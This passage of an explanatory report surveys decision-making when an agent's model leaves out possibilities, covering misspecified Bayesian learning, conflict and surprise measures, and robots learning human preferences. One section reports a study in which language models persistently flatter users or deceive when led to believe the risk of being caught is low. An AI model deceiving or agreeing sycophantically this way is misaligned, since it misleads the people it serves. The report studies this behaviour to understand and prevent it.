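This example breaks both conditions, and fixing only one may not be enough. If the job loss is independent of the flood and has a probability of 0.5, insuring still scores higher than declining, 4.237 to 4.226. If the independent probability is only 0.1, declining scores higher, 4.474 to 4.465. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. A small model can give the same choice as a larger one even when an omission breaks them, if the omission's effect is small compared with the gap between the options.

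### Decisions that survive growing awareness

Grant and Quiggin also apply their conditions to an agent who becomes aware of new propositions over time. They call a strategy *sequentially consistent* if the agent, looking back with greater awareness but ignoring information that arrived after each decision, would still regard each one as the best to have made at the time. A homeowner who declined insurance and then had a flood may regret the result, but the flood doesn't count against her decision. Realising that a flood would always have meant losing the job does count against it.

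To guarantee sequential consistency, the conditions must hold at every step. Each new batch of propositions must be independent of everything the agent already considers, and its utility must combine with the existing utility by the same kind of formula. The agent can then keep its old plan and choose only among the newly discovered options.

An adviser who points out new possibilities may help the agent if the conditions fail, but if they hold, the adviser adds to the agent's workload without changing any of its decisions.

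Grant and Quiggin describe the conditions as "quite stringent". The conditions suit background risks, such as an unrelated illness in a car buyer's family, but not a rival hypothesis missing from the list. In the clinic, a patient with disease C has neither A nor B, so C cannot be independent of them. The loss from treating for A also depends on whether the patient has C, so separability fails too.

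The agent also cannot check the conditions for propositions it has never thought of. In Grant and Quiggin's framework, it cannot know for certain that such propositions exist, but it may infer from experience that its models tend to be incomplete. They allow it then to supplement expected utility with a rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

### Letting further thought overturn a choice

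An alternative is to give up the guarantee and accept that a larger model may change the answer. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui, 2013; written around 1989) treats each analysis of a decision as an argument for an act. The argument is *defeasible*, meaning that a better argument, typically one that takes more into account, can defeat it.

In Loui's example, he is deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car. The economy car is worth 2 units of utility, and the probability that his department will pay for the Alfa is 0.4. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. The Alfa's expected utility is therefore 3.4, which gives him an argument for renting it. Then he considers how the head of department will react, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4. The Alfa's expected utility falls to 0.8, and the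 new argument for the economy car defeats the earlier argument for the Alfa.

A third argument can defeat the second and so reinstate the first. Suppose option X is worth 3, and someone objects that option Y is worth 5. If a fuller look at Y shows it is worth only 2, the original case for X stands again unchanged. Loui sees this as an advantage over building an answer to every objection into the first analysis.

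Loui's method also assumes separability only until he learns of an exception, whereas Grant and Quiggin need it to be true. By default, he adds the values of two features. If smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, the default for both is −70, but someone who knows that the combination is worth −60 can state this as an exception. The homeowner could start from the same default and drop it when she notices that the flood and the job loss make each other worse.

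Loui reads Savage as saying that making more considerations explicit could never change a choice, because an ideal agent has already taken them into account implicitly. This fairly describes Savage's ideal, but Savage knew that a real small world might fall short of it.

An agent that changes its mind in this way seems open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. It may commit to one act when it would have chosen another after further deliberation, and the two acts together may guarantee a loss. Loui, following the philosopher Henry Kyburg, answers that such Dutch books are hypothetical and harmless. Nobody would take the second act after committing to the first, and Loui's model doesn't include simultaneous acts.

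This works against bets that the agent would hold at the same time, but less well against a sequence. Suppose the homeowner already has the policy, her wealth is 100 and her utility is logarithmic. Using the small model, she sells the policy for 8. She then thinks of the job loss and buys the policy back for 10, so she has lost 2 for certain. Buying it back was still right, because her expected utility is 4.533 with the policy and 4.503 without it. She lost the 2 because she thought of the job loss too late, and sticking to her first choice for the sake of consistency would have been worse.

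Loui has no general rule for when to stop deliberating. He imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa to ask about the Alfa. Raiffa asks for every relevant consideration, then for only the important ones when Loui objects to the phone bill. To identify those, they could model the expected utility of leaving each consideration out, or they could start with whatever comes to mind and refine the model later, which Loui prefers. He concludes that "at some level, one has to take one's chances", because choosing the best moment to stop would take further reasoning, which would need its own stopping point.

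### Why more data may not help

An agent can improve its model by thinking or by collecting data. If the true hypothesis is among those it considers, a Bayesian agent normally finds it with enough independent observations. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is misspecified, meaning it leaves out the true process, the posterior still ends up confined to a limited set of hypotheses under certain conditions.

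These are the hypotheses closest to the truth by a measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a coin that lands heads with true probability q, the divergence of the hypothesis that the probability is p is

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how far the hypothesis's log-likelihood falls below the truth's, on average, per toss. After n tosses, the hypothesis's likelihood is therefore roughly e<sup>−nD</sup> times the truth's. When we compare two hypotheses on the list, the truth's likelihood cancels, and the likelihood ratio grows exponentially in favor of the one with the smaller D.

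*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin and an agent who considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the probability of heads. The posterior settles on 0.6, which has the lowest divergence, at 0.020 compared with 0.087 for 0.3. If the agent starts with equal priors and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, it will consider 0.6 almost 800 times as probable as 0.3. With more tosses, it becomes practically certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, even though the coin is fair.

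Whether an error in the agent's model matters depends on the choice. An agent who believes a fair coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads will pay 0.55 for a ticket that wins 1 on heads, and will lose 0.05 per toss on average. If the ticket costs 0.4, the agent is right to buy it, because its expected value with a fair coin is 0.5.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. When the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the fair coin's probability of heads, each toss is equally likely to raise or lower the log odds by the same amount. The posterior therefore swings forever between near certainty of 0.25 and near certainty of 0.75. Esponda and Pouzo trace this example to Berk.

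The clinic's program could have the same trouble if it repeated both tests many times on a patient with disease C, assuming the repetitions are independent. About 90% of the results would be positive on both tests, which favors neither A nor B. But 5% would be positive on test 1 alone, and each of these multiplies the odds of A by 361. Unless positives on test 2 alone are just as common, the program will become certain that the patient has A.

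Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a fixed number of parameters. In one of their examples, a statistician estimates how one quantity depends on another and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Under the paper's conditions, the posterior still converges to the right relationship. So a misspecified model can be right about one question even if it is never right about another, and it is safe for decisions that depend only on the first.

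### When the agent's choices produce the data

The agent's choice doesn't affect how the coin lands. In many other decisions, what the agent learns depends on what it chooses, and then even a correct model may not be enough.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study an agent that chooses an action x and observes a result α + βx plus random noise. It has to learn both α and β, which it can do only if x varies enough. But the agent picks x based on its current beliefs, so its actions settle as its beliefs do, and it stops learning about β.

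Suppose, for example, sales are really 2x for an advertising campaign of size x, and the campaign costs x²/2. The best size is 2, for a profit of 2. An advertiser who believes sales are 1 + x will choose a size of 1 and expect sales of 2. Average sales will be 2, so nothing will seem wrong, but the profit will be only 1.5.

Kaji and colleagues prove that this is the usual outcome. Their theorem requires the action to change smoothly with the agent's beliefs and to respond to changes in the estimated β even when those changes leave the predicted result unchanged. For almost every true α and β that meet these conditions, the agent's estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one. The theorem covers an agent that maximises its payoff one period at a time, which they consider natural for AI agents that take over a recurring decision. It does not cover an agent that keeps adjusting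 its action to hold the predicted result at a target, and such an agent may well learn the truth.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study agents that have a misspecified model and whose data depend on their own choices, and apply this analysis to language models. In their main example, an agent can answer a mistaken user honestly or *sycophantically*, by agreeing with the mistake. The user approves of an honest answer with probability p<sub>H</sub> and of a sycophantic one with probability p<sub>S</sub>. The agent's model has only one parameter, θ, which is the probability that the user approves of a sycophantic answer. The model sets the probability of approval for an honest answer to 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

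Suppose p<sub>H</sub> is 0.8 and p<sub>S</sub> is 0.6. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and estimates θ at 0.6. It then expects honesty to get only 40% approval, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest sees 80% approval, estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. Both habits are stable, though honesty is better. If both probabilities are below 0.5, neither habit is stable, because the agent always expects more approval from the answer it isn't giving.

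The theorem is that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if and only if p<sub>H</sub> > 0.5 > p<sub>S</sub>. With a correct model, p<sub>H</sub> > p<sub>S</sub> would be enough. The small model is therefore guaranteed to give the same choice as the correct one only in part of the range where honesty is the better choice.

A second theorem concerns an agent that can deceive but risks getting caught. The agent considers only a fixed range of values for that risk, and the true risk is high enough to make honesty the better choice. If the whole range lies below the threshold at which honesty becomes better, the agent keeps deceiving however often it gets caught, because its posterior can move no higher than the top of the range. If the whole range lies above the threshold, the agent is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is stable, but the theory does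 not rule out deception.

Xu and colleagues tested both theorems on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They did not retrain the models, but included each model's ten most recent choices and results in its prompt. Each model made 50 choices in a row. For sycophancy, they tried 100 combinations of p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>S</sub>, with ten runs of each. The models were reliably honest where the theorem predicted they would be. They varied widely between runs when both probabilities were high, and switched answers most often when both were low.

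In the deception case, honesty earned 10 points, successful deception 100 and failed deception −100, so deception had the higher expected score only when the risk of failure was below 0.45. The researchers used the system prompt to make a model believe that this risk was at most 0.1, at least 0.9, or between 0.1 and 0.6. Models with the low range deceived almost every time, even when the true risk was close to 1. Models with the high range almost never did, even when there was no risk. With the middle range, deception became less common as the true risk rose, but often continued above 0.45.

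The theorems are sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence that language models reason this way. The sycophancy test would show the same pattern if the models followed a much simpler rule of repeating an answer that won approval and switching after one that didn't. In the deception test, the models may just have been following the system prompt. The results don't show that ordinary training leaves a model with a fixed range of beliefs.

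Xu and colleagues recommend designing an agent's beliefs so that it can't justify unsafe behaviour, for example by making it unable to believe that deception is low-risk. This may mean deliberately giving the agent a false model. The false model is harmless as long as it leads to the same choice as the true one, but the agent won't be able to learn from evidence that its caution is misplaced.

### Worlds that are small relative to memory

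So far, this report has called a model small if it leaves something out, but *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) uses "small" differently. Its agent has the complete list of N possible states but only M memory states, which are the conditions its memory can be in. In each period, the agent guesses the true state, receives a noisy signal and moves to another memory state. A world is small if N/M is small, so the same problem can be a small world for one agent and a big one for another.

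A Bayesian with unlimited memory would eventually learn which of N hypotheses is true and always guess correctly. Leung proves that the best agent with M memory states approaches this performance exponentially fast as M/N grows. Its long-run loss is less than K × r<sup>m</sup>, where m is (M − 1)/N rounded down, and K and r < 1 are constants that depend on the problem. A simple design achieves this, in which the agent keeps a separate chain of memory states for each hypothesis and moves outward along a chain when a signal supports that hypothesis. When a signal supports another hypothesis, the agent moves back only with a small probability, so that it doesn't switch guesses too readily.

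If the number of states grows at least as fast as the memory, however, the agent chooses almost every possible guess only a negligible fraction of the time, whatever the true state. If no small group of states holds much of the prior probability, the agent's chance of being right falls towards zero.

In between, it can be best to ignore some states of the world altogether. One of Leung's examples has three equally likely states of the world, three memory states and three signals, one pointing to each state of the world. Suppose the correct signal is 1.5 times as likely as each wrong one. An agent that uses one memory state for each state of the world guesses correctly 43% of the time. If it ignores the third state of the world and uses all its memory to tell the other two apart, it can be right about 69% of the time when one of those two is true and never when the third is, which averages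 46%. When the correct signal is more than three times as likely as each wrong one, considering all three is better than ignoring one.

Leung shows that the states worth ignoring are improbable, unimportant or hard to tell apart from others. Two agents with the same prior and signals may disagree forever if one has more memory, because they ignore different states.

Extra memory would not help the clinic's program, which has no information about disease C. But Leung's model explains why someone who knew about C might still leave it out of a program with little memory. They would have to weigh C's rarity, at only 2% of patients, against the harm of treating it as A or B, which is ten times the harm of confusing A with B.

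## Cheap tests that a model no longer fits

The posterior of a misspecified model can look normal, as it does when both of the clinic's tests are positive. An agent needs an *adequacy test* to notice the problem. This is a quick calculation that signals when the working model may not cover the present case. The test has to take little computation, because an agent that could run a fuller model on every case would do that instead.

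### Why a low probability is not a warning

The simplest test, which raises an alarm when the observations have a low probability under the model, can raise false alarms because any long list of observations is improbable. Every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses, for example, has a probability of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Even the most likely result can be improbable. Laskey (2013), in *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment*, gives the example of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. The most likely result of ten tosses is ten heads, which has a probability of only 0.35.

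A low probability therefore means something only in comparison with another number. Statisticians usually compare it with the probability of the same data under a rival model. That comparison doesn't help an agent that is running the test to decide whether to look for a rival. As Laskey says in *Conflict and Surprise*, having to build the alternative first would defeat the purpose of the test.

### Habbema's surprising observations

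In his 1976 work on medical diagnosis, J. D. F. Habbema proposed comparing an observed result with the other results that the model allows. His *surprise index* is the total probability of all the results that are no more probable than the observed one. If the index falls below a threshold, the case is flagged for extra attention. Habbema thought a threshold between 1% and 10% would be realistic. If the model is right, the share of cases flagged is no larger than the threshold.

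In the clinic, two positive tests have a probability of 0.0475 under the working model, and so do two negative ones. Every other result is more probable. The surprise index is therefore their sum, 0.095, which raises an alarm at a threshold of 10% but not at 5%.

Many Bayesians would object to the surprise index because it depends partly on the probabilities of data that did not occur. This violates the *likelihood principle*, which says that only the probability of the data that did occur is relevant. Laskey replies that the principle applies to a model the agent really believes, whereas here the agent is asking whether an approximation is still good enough. This seems right, since an agent that fully believed its model would have no reason to test it.

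The practical problem is harder to avoid. Thirty yes-or-no findings have more than a billion possible combinations, and the index requires a sum over all the improbable ones. In 1990, Laskey first proposed dividing the probability of the data by the average probability of the data the model might produce. In the clinic the average is 0.414, so two positive tests are about a ninth as probable as the average result. This calculation is also too large for most large networks.

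The index can also miss an obvious misfit. If a coin is fair, every sequence of 100 tosses is equally probable, so no sequence is surprising by this measure, including 100 heads in a row. We find 100 heads suspicious because we have a biased coin in mind, but the index doesn't account for alternatives.

### Jensen's conflict measure

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure that takes almost no extra computation. They used *Bayesian networks*, diagrams with a node for each variable, arrows for the direct dependencies, and a table of probabilities for each node. HUGIN is a method for calculating with such networks. MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, was one of the largest at the time.

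The builders of MUNIN had already tried to deal with unforeseen cases by adding *catch-all hypotheses*, such as "other", to cover possibilities the model didn't list. But nobody can say what findings to expect from a patient with "other", so they had to feed conflicting data into the network and adjust the numbers until "other" became probable in the right cases. The extra states could also make the calculations far larger.

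Jensen and colleagues start instead from the idea that the findings in a coherent case support one another. A disease that causes one symptom usually causes others, so these symptoms should appear together more often than they would by chance. For findings x, …, y, the measure is

conf(x, …, y) = log<sub>2</sub> [P(x) × … × P(y) ÷ P(x, …, y)]

The numerator is the probability the findings would have if they were unrelated, and the denominator is their joint probability under the model. A positive value suggests a conflict. A conflict of K bits means that the findings would be 2<sup>K</sup> times as probable if they were unrelated as they are under the model.

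In their example, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off Sherlock Holmes's alarm. Holmes also has a seismometer at home, which reacts to earthquakes and to people walking about. Watson phones to say that the alarm has gone off, but the seismometer shows no vibration. The posterior probabilities of a burglary and an earthquake look ordinary. But the conflict between the two findings is 4.5 bits, which means they would be about 23 times as probable together if they were independent.

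The researchers also tried the measure on the part of MUNIN that covers a thumb muscle. They asked the model's builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of normal findings, and were surprised to get a conflict of 23.3 bits. They split the total into conflicts between groups of findings, which led them to one small part of the network. Andreassen then realised that he had given them 200 microvolts for a measurement that should have been 540. With the right value, the conflict fell to −1.5 bits.

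This is only one case, but the measure revealed an error that nobody was looking for. However, the error was in the data, not the model. Jensen and colleagues accept that a network can't distinguish flawed data from a case it doesn't cover, such as a blood sample from a man in a program for monitoring pregnancies.

In the clinic example, each test is positive for half of all patients under the working model. If the tests were independent, both would be positive with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but under the model this probability is 0.0475. The ratio is 5.26, so the conflict is log₂ 5.26 ≈ 2.4 bits.

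Jensen and colleagues had no general rule for how large a positive value must be to matter, and said that this needed more work. Laskey shows that the measure can be positive even when the model is correct. In her example this happens 55% of the time, but the positive values are all below 0.03 bits. She also shows that the average conflict under a correct model is never positive, because it equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and its independent version. A small positive value is therefore no cause for concern, and the agent needs to know how often a large one would occur by chance.

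### How evidence shifts weight to what the model omits

Laskey begins with the larger model that the agent would prefer if it could compute it. The working model rests on background assumptions, which for the clinic amount to "the patient has A or B". Let e be the small probability that these assumptions are false. Let P<sub>a</sub>(x) be the probability of the observations x if the assumptions hold, which the working model supplies, and P<sub>o</sub>(x) their probability if the assumptions fail. The assumptions either hold or fail, so

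P(x) = (1 − e) × P<sub>a</sub>(x) + e × P<sub>o</sub>(x)

Before any evidence arrives, e is small and P<sub>a</sub> is a good approximation to P. Bayes' rule then gives the unmodelled part a new weight, e*:

e* = e × P<sub>o</sub>(x) ÷ [(1 − e) × P<sub>a</sub>(x) + e × P<sub>o</sub>(x)]

It is easier to see what happens in the form of odds:

e* ÷ (1 − e*) = [e ÷ (1 − e)] × [P<sub>o</sub>(x) ÷ P<sub>a</sub>(x)]

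The working model stops being a good approximation when the second ratio is large enough to offset the small first ratio. If the observations are equally improbable under P<sub>o</sub> and P<sub>a</sub>, e does not change, however improbable they are, so a low probability is not in itself a warning.

In the clinic, e is 2%, the share of patients who have disease C, and C produces two positive tests with probability 0.9. The weight of C after two positive tests is therefore 0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.98 × 0.0475 + 0.02 × 0.9), or about 28%. If only test 1 is positive, the weight falls to about 0.2%. A model that leaves out C is therefore excellent for a patient with only test 1 positive, but badly wrong for a patient with two positive tests.

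We can do this calculation only because we know about C. The program doesn't have P<sub>o</sub>, and getting it would require the work that the small model was meant to avoid.

### Straw models and a limit on false alarms

Laskey replaces P<sub>o</sub> with a *straw model*, a simple alternative that nobody believes, used only to check whether the working model fits worse than it should. The index of surprise is log<sub>2</sub>[P<sub>s</sub>(x) ÷ P<sub>a</sub>(x)], where P<sub>s</sub> is the straw model. Jensen's measure is the special case in which the straw model treats all the findings as independent.

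Her theorem gives a threshold for the index. If the working model is correct, the probability that a straw model fixed in advance fits the data better by K bits or more is at most 2<sup>−K</sup>.

The proof starts with the results x for which P<sub>s</sub>(x) is at least 2<sup>K</sup> times P<sub>a</sub>(x). For each of them, P<sub>a</sub>(x) is at most 2<sup>−K</sup> × P<sub>s</sub>(x). Summing this inequality over all these results shows that the probability of getting any of them under the working model is at most 2<sup>−K</sup>, because their probabilities under the straw model can't add up to more than one.

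For the clinic's 2.4 bits, the limit is 2<sup>−2.4</sup>, or 0.19. The true chance of such a reading under the working model is 0.095, because two negative tests also give 2.4 bits. Either way, the reading is weak evidence against the model. The limit is about 4% for Holmes's 4.5 bits and less than one in ten million for MUNIN's 23.3 bits. Jensen and colleagues therefore had good reason to go back to Andreassen.

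The comparison model has to be fixed before the data are in, because afterwards anyone can write down a model that gives the data a probability of one, and it will fit far better than the working model.

The theorem limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a model that no longer fits. To detect a poor fit, the modeller has to think about how the model might fail and choose a straw model that would fit well in those cases. Suppose the clinic's modeller has no particular disease in mind but suspects that some condition might make both tests positive. A second straw model could then give two positive tests a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three results.

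| Test result | Working model | Index with independence | Index with "both positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only test 1 positive | 0.4525 | −0.9 bits | −3.8 bits |
| Only test 2 positive | 0.4525 | −0.9 bits | −3.8 bits |
| Both positive | 0.0475 | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| Neither positive | 0.0475 | 2.4 bits | −0.5 bits |

Of every 10,000 patients, 200 have C, and about 180 of those test positive twice. With independence as the straw model, the program also raises an alarm for about 930 patients who have A or B. Using the second straw model halves that number, because the program no longer flags patients who test negative twice, who hardly ever have C.

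Kim and Valtorta (2013, written in 1995), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, show that a computer can construct another kind of straw model automatically. It keeps the diseases and findings and drops everything else, such as the patient's age and sex. In their fictitious network for breast and liver cancer, a lump in the breast is typical of women and diabetes is typical of men. A patient has both, along with a positive X-ray. The network gives this combination a probability of 0.0388, and treating the findings as independent gives 0.0227, so Jensen's measure shows no conflict. Kim and Valtorta's straw model gives 0.0551, which they report as a conflict. But the difference is only half a bit, and by Laskey's theorem a correct model might produce one that large up to 70% of the time. The example therefore doesn't show that the network has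 failed, only that the choice of straw model can change the sign of the index.

### Rebuttals

The modeller can sometimes say exactly when a probability will stop applying. In *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment*, Laskey calls such a condition a *rebuttal*, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For instance, the clinic might store the note "not valid if the patient takes steroids" alongside test 2's error rates. If the program is then told that a patient takes steroids, it has to revise the model, whatever the test results are.

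Nobody can list every exception, so Laskey sorts them into four levels. The program lists explicit exceptions as rebuttals. It generated implicit exceptions while building the model and can easily regenerate them. It could find background exceptions by searching further. Embedded exceptions are outside its knowledge. Explicit exceptions take the most work to maintain and are the easiest to notice. Disease C is an embedded exception, so no rebuttal will help.

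Her example is a household robot that finds a necklace missing and suspects the maid. It records two rebuttals, that the necklace is misplaced and that someone else took it. Later a colleague says she has known the maid for years and that the maid is honest. This conflicts with the robot's conclusion, so it goes back to the second rebuttal and remembers that children were playing in the room.

A program can also include a general rebuttal, the hypothesis that some part of the model has failed for an unspecified reason. *Conflict and Surprise* represents this with a simple straw model, in which the faulty part no longer depends on anything else. Suppose that test 2 malfunctions in 1% of cases, and its result is then a coin toss. Two positive tests have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if test 2 malfunctions, compared with 0.0475 if it works. Seeing two positives therefore raises the probability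 of a fault from 1% to about 5%.

The ratio is the same 5.26 as in Jensen's measure, because with only two tests, breaking one link makes the results independent. So the program can't distinguish a faulty test from an unknown disease from these two results alone. Repeating test 2 with new equipment might show which it is.

### Rare cases and uncovered cases

High conflict may also occur when a patient has a rare disease that is already in the model. Jensen and colleagues add a flood to Holmes's network as a possible cause of the alarm, with a probability of one in a thousand. The conflict is still 4.5 bits, because a flood is so improbable that it barely affects the joint probability of the findings.

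To find out whether a hypothesis H explains the conflict, they add it to the findings as though Holmes had observed it. The conflict then becomes

conf(x, …, y, H) = conf(x, …, y) − log<sub>2</sub>[P(H given x, …, y) ÷ P(H)]

If the findings raise the probability of H by more bits than there are in the conflict, the new value is negative and H can explain the findings. Here the findings make a flood about 49 times as probable as before, which is 5.6 bits, so a flood can explain them. A flood is still unlikely, with a probability of about 5%. When Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 84%.

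If the clinic's program had C on its list, two positive tests would still give a conflict of about 2.0 bits. But they would also make C 14 times as probable, a rise of 3.8 bits, which would explain the conflict as a rare case. Without C, two positive tests make neither A nor B more probable, so nothing in the model explains the conflict.

Laskey similarly advises the agent to look for a further observation that the rare hypothesis makes probable and its rivals do not, as Holmes did at the window. If the observation turns up, the conflict normally falls. She recommends a closer look at improbable cases even when the model covers them, because modellers tend to take less care over situations they don't expect.

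### Testing again and again

Laskey's theorem covers a single test. If a program runs the test on 100 patients, it will produce, on average, nine or ten readings of 2.4 bits even if its model is perfect. So an agent that keeps checking needs a limit on the chance that it will *ever* raise a false alarm.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test in an artificial environment where a learner predicts a series of labels. A *catch-all predictor* counts how often each result has occurred so far, without assuming any theory. The *structural evidence* is the log probability that the catch-all predictor has given to all the data, minus the log probability of the same data under the best-fitting hypothesis in the learner's current family.

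If the family contains the truth, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the learner keeps checking. This follows from *Ville's inequality*, a 1939 result about fair games. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each result at odds that are fair according to the true hypothesis. If the gambler always spreads the whole fortune across the possible results in proportion to the catch-all's predictions, the fortune always equals the catch-all's probability for the data divided by the true hypothesis's. Because the game is fair, the expected fortune stays at one dollar. If the chance of ever reaching 100 dollars were more than 1%, the gambler could stop there and expect to finish with more than a dollar, which is impossible. The learner divides by the best-fitting hypothesis's probability instead, which is at least as high as the true one's, so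 the learner's ratio is never larger than the gambler's fortune.

Suppose the clinic repeats both tests on one patient, and both are positive every time. The catch-all starts by giving each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4. Its probability for two positives rises to 2/5 on the second round and 3/6 on the third. Under either disease A or disease B, the probability of two positives is 0.0475 on every round.

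| Rounds with both tests positive | Catch-all predictor | A or B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00226 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.000107 | 467 |

The ratio passes 100 in the third round, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The posterior is still split evenly between A and B. A third disease could explain the alarm, but so could something in the patient's blood that interferes with test 2 in the same way every time. In that case, the model's mistake is assuming that repeated tests are independent.

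This kind of evidence differs from surprise at the latest observation. Li and colleagues flip 8% of their labels at random, and a flipped label can be very surprising even though nothing is wrong with the learner's hypotheses. Small deviations that keep recurring in the same place are less striking individually, but they add up. (Whether strong evidence justifies a larger model also depends on the price of the model and how long the agent will use it.)

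Rare failures take much longer to show up in a whole population. Under the working model, 4.75% of patients test positive on both tests, but the true figure is about 6.5%. A catch-all predictor that learns this frequency as it goes would typically need around 3,000 patients to reach a ratio of 100. Summing Jensen's measure across patients would never reveal the failure, because ordinary patients fit the working model so much better than independence that the total falls by about half a bit per patient, and the few patients with C can't make up for it.

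### Comparing the model with data it simulates

Another approach needs no rival model at all. The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that Bayesians should check their models against data, and Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, build on Box's work. They recommend *posterior predictive checks*:

1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Draw parameter values from the posterior and use them to simulate a new data set of the same size. Repeat this many times.
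3. Choose a quantity T that would be large if the model failed in a way that matters.
4. Find the share of simulated data sets in which T is larger than in the real data. If the share is tiny, the model has a problem.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to check a model's fit with graphs rather than a single number. Gelman and colleagues had fitted a model of American voting in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. Plots of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary between states, the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, and they expanded it again.

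They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true. Gelman and Shalizi believe that all models in social science are false, and that enough data will show this for any of them. Researchers check a model to find out *how* it fails, so that they can improve it. Gelman and Shalizi also doubt that a "none of the above" hypothesis would solve the problem, because even if someone could calculate its likelihood, it would generally change the posterior substantially. In the clinic, for example, an omitted possibility went from 2% to 28% after two tests.

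For the clinic, T could be the number of patients with two positive tests. In simulations of 1,000 patients from the working model, the average is 47.5, and fewer than 1% of the simulations have 65 or more. The real figure will be around 65, so this check will often detect the problem. It needs only a third as many patients as the catch-all predictor because it is done once, on one quantity chosen in advance. But if T is the number of patients with a positive result on test 1, the real figure will be around 509 and the expected figure is 500, a difference too small to notice.

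Choosing T is therefore much like choosing a straw model. The researcher doesn't have to write down an alternative, but someone who decides to count double positives already has an idea of what could go wrong. Passing a check is good evidence for the model only if a bad model would probably have failed it. Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call this property the *severity* of the test.

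Critics say posterior predictive checks are not severe enough because they use the same data to fit and test the model. If the clinic had estimated the error rates of its tests from the same 1,000 patients, those estimates would already reflect some of the extra double positives. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) describes the same complaint about a measure of conflict at a single node of a network. One remedy it describes is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. An agent with plenty of past cases can easily do this.

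### A robot that loses confidence in its hypotheses

The same problem arises when the data come from a person trying to teach a machine. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot considers three *features* that a person might care about: efficiency, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Each of its hypotheses weights these features differently. If the person pushes the arm away from their body to keep coffee off their clothes, none of the hypotheses is right.

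Robots that learn people's preferences from their movements usually assume that people act roughly in line with those preferences, and a number β measures how closely. If β is zero, the person moves at random, and if it is very large, the person follows their preferences perfectly. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer β together with the weights that describe the person's preferences. If the best-fitting β is low for every hypothesis about those weights, no hypothesis explains the person's movements much better than random movement does, and the robot can stop and ask.

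Twelve people showed the robot how to move the cup. The robot's features included distance from the laptop but not distance from the person's body. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right hypothesis with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept it away from their bodies, its confidence in every hypothesis was low.

The researchers then changed the starting position so that some of the routes around the person's body also avoided the laptop. Given one of these routes, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The method also had trouble with people who knew what they wanted but found it hard to demonstrate. The ideal way to keep the cup close to the table was to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot could identify their preference clearly only after seeing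 all twelve demonstrations.

In a further study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it while it was moving. The robot didn't ask questions, but it learned less from corrections that its hypotheses couldn't explain. This significantly reduced errors when people corrected something outside those hypotheses. The robot still didn't learn what they wanted, but it avoided learning something false. When the hypotheses covered what people were correcting, the method made no significant difference.

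Bobu and colleagues think the most serious limitation is that a flexible set of hypotheses can explain almost any single demonstration. The robot then mistakes a missing feature for a little noise, and only many varied demonstrations will reveal the problem. The robot also can't tell whether it lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people make mistakes.

A later paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), describes a way to make the person's input more informative by looking at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If people always hold the cup upright but carry it past the laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with twelve people, the learned behaviour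 improved by about 2% of the possible range when the robot named the feature, and got slightly worse when it asked for demonstrations without naming it. The researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study supports asking about a specific feature but doesn't test whether the robot can identify the right one. The robot also can't ask about features outside the list it chooses from.

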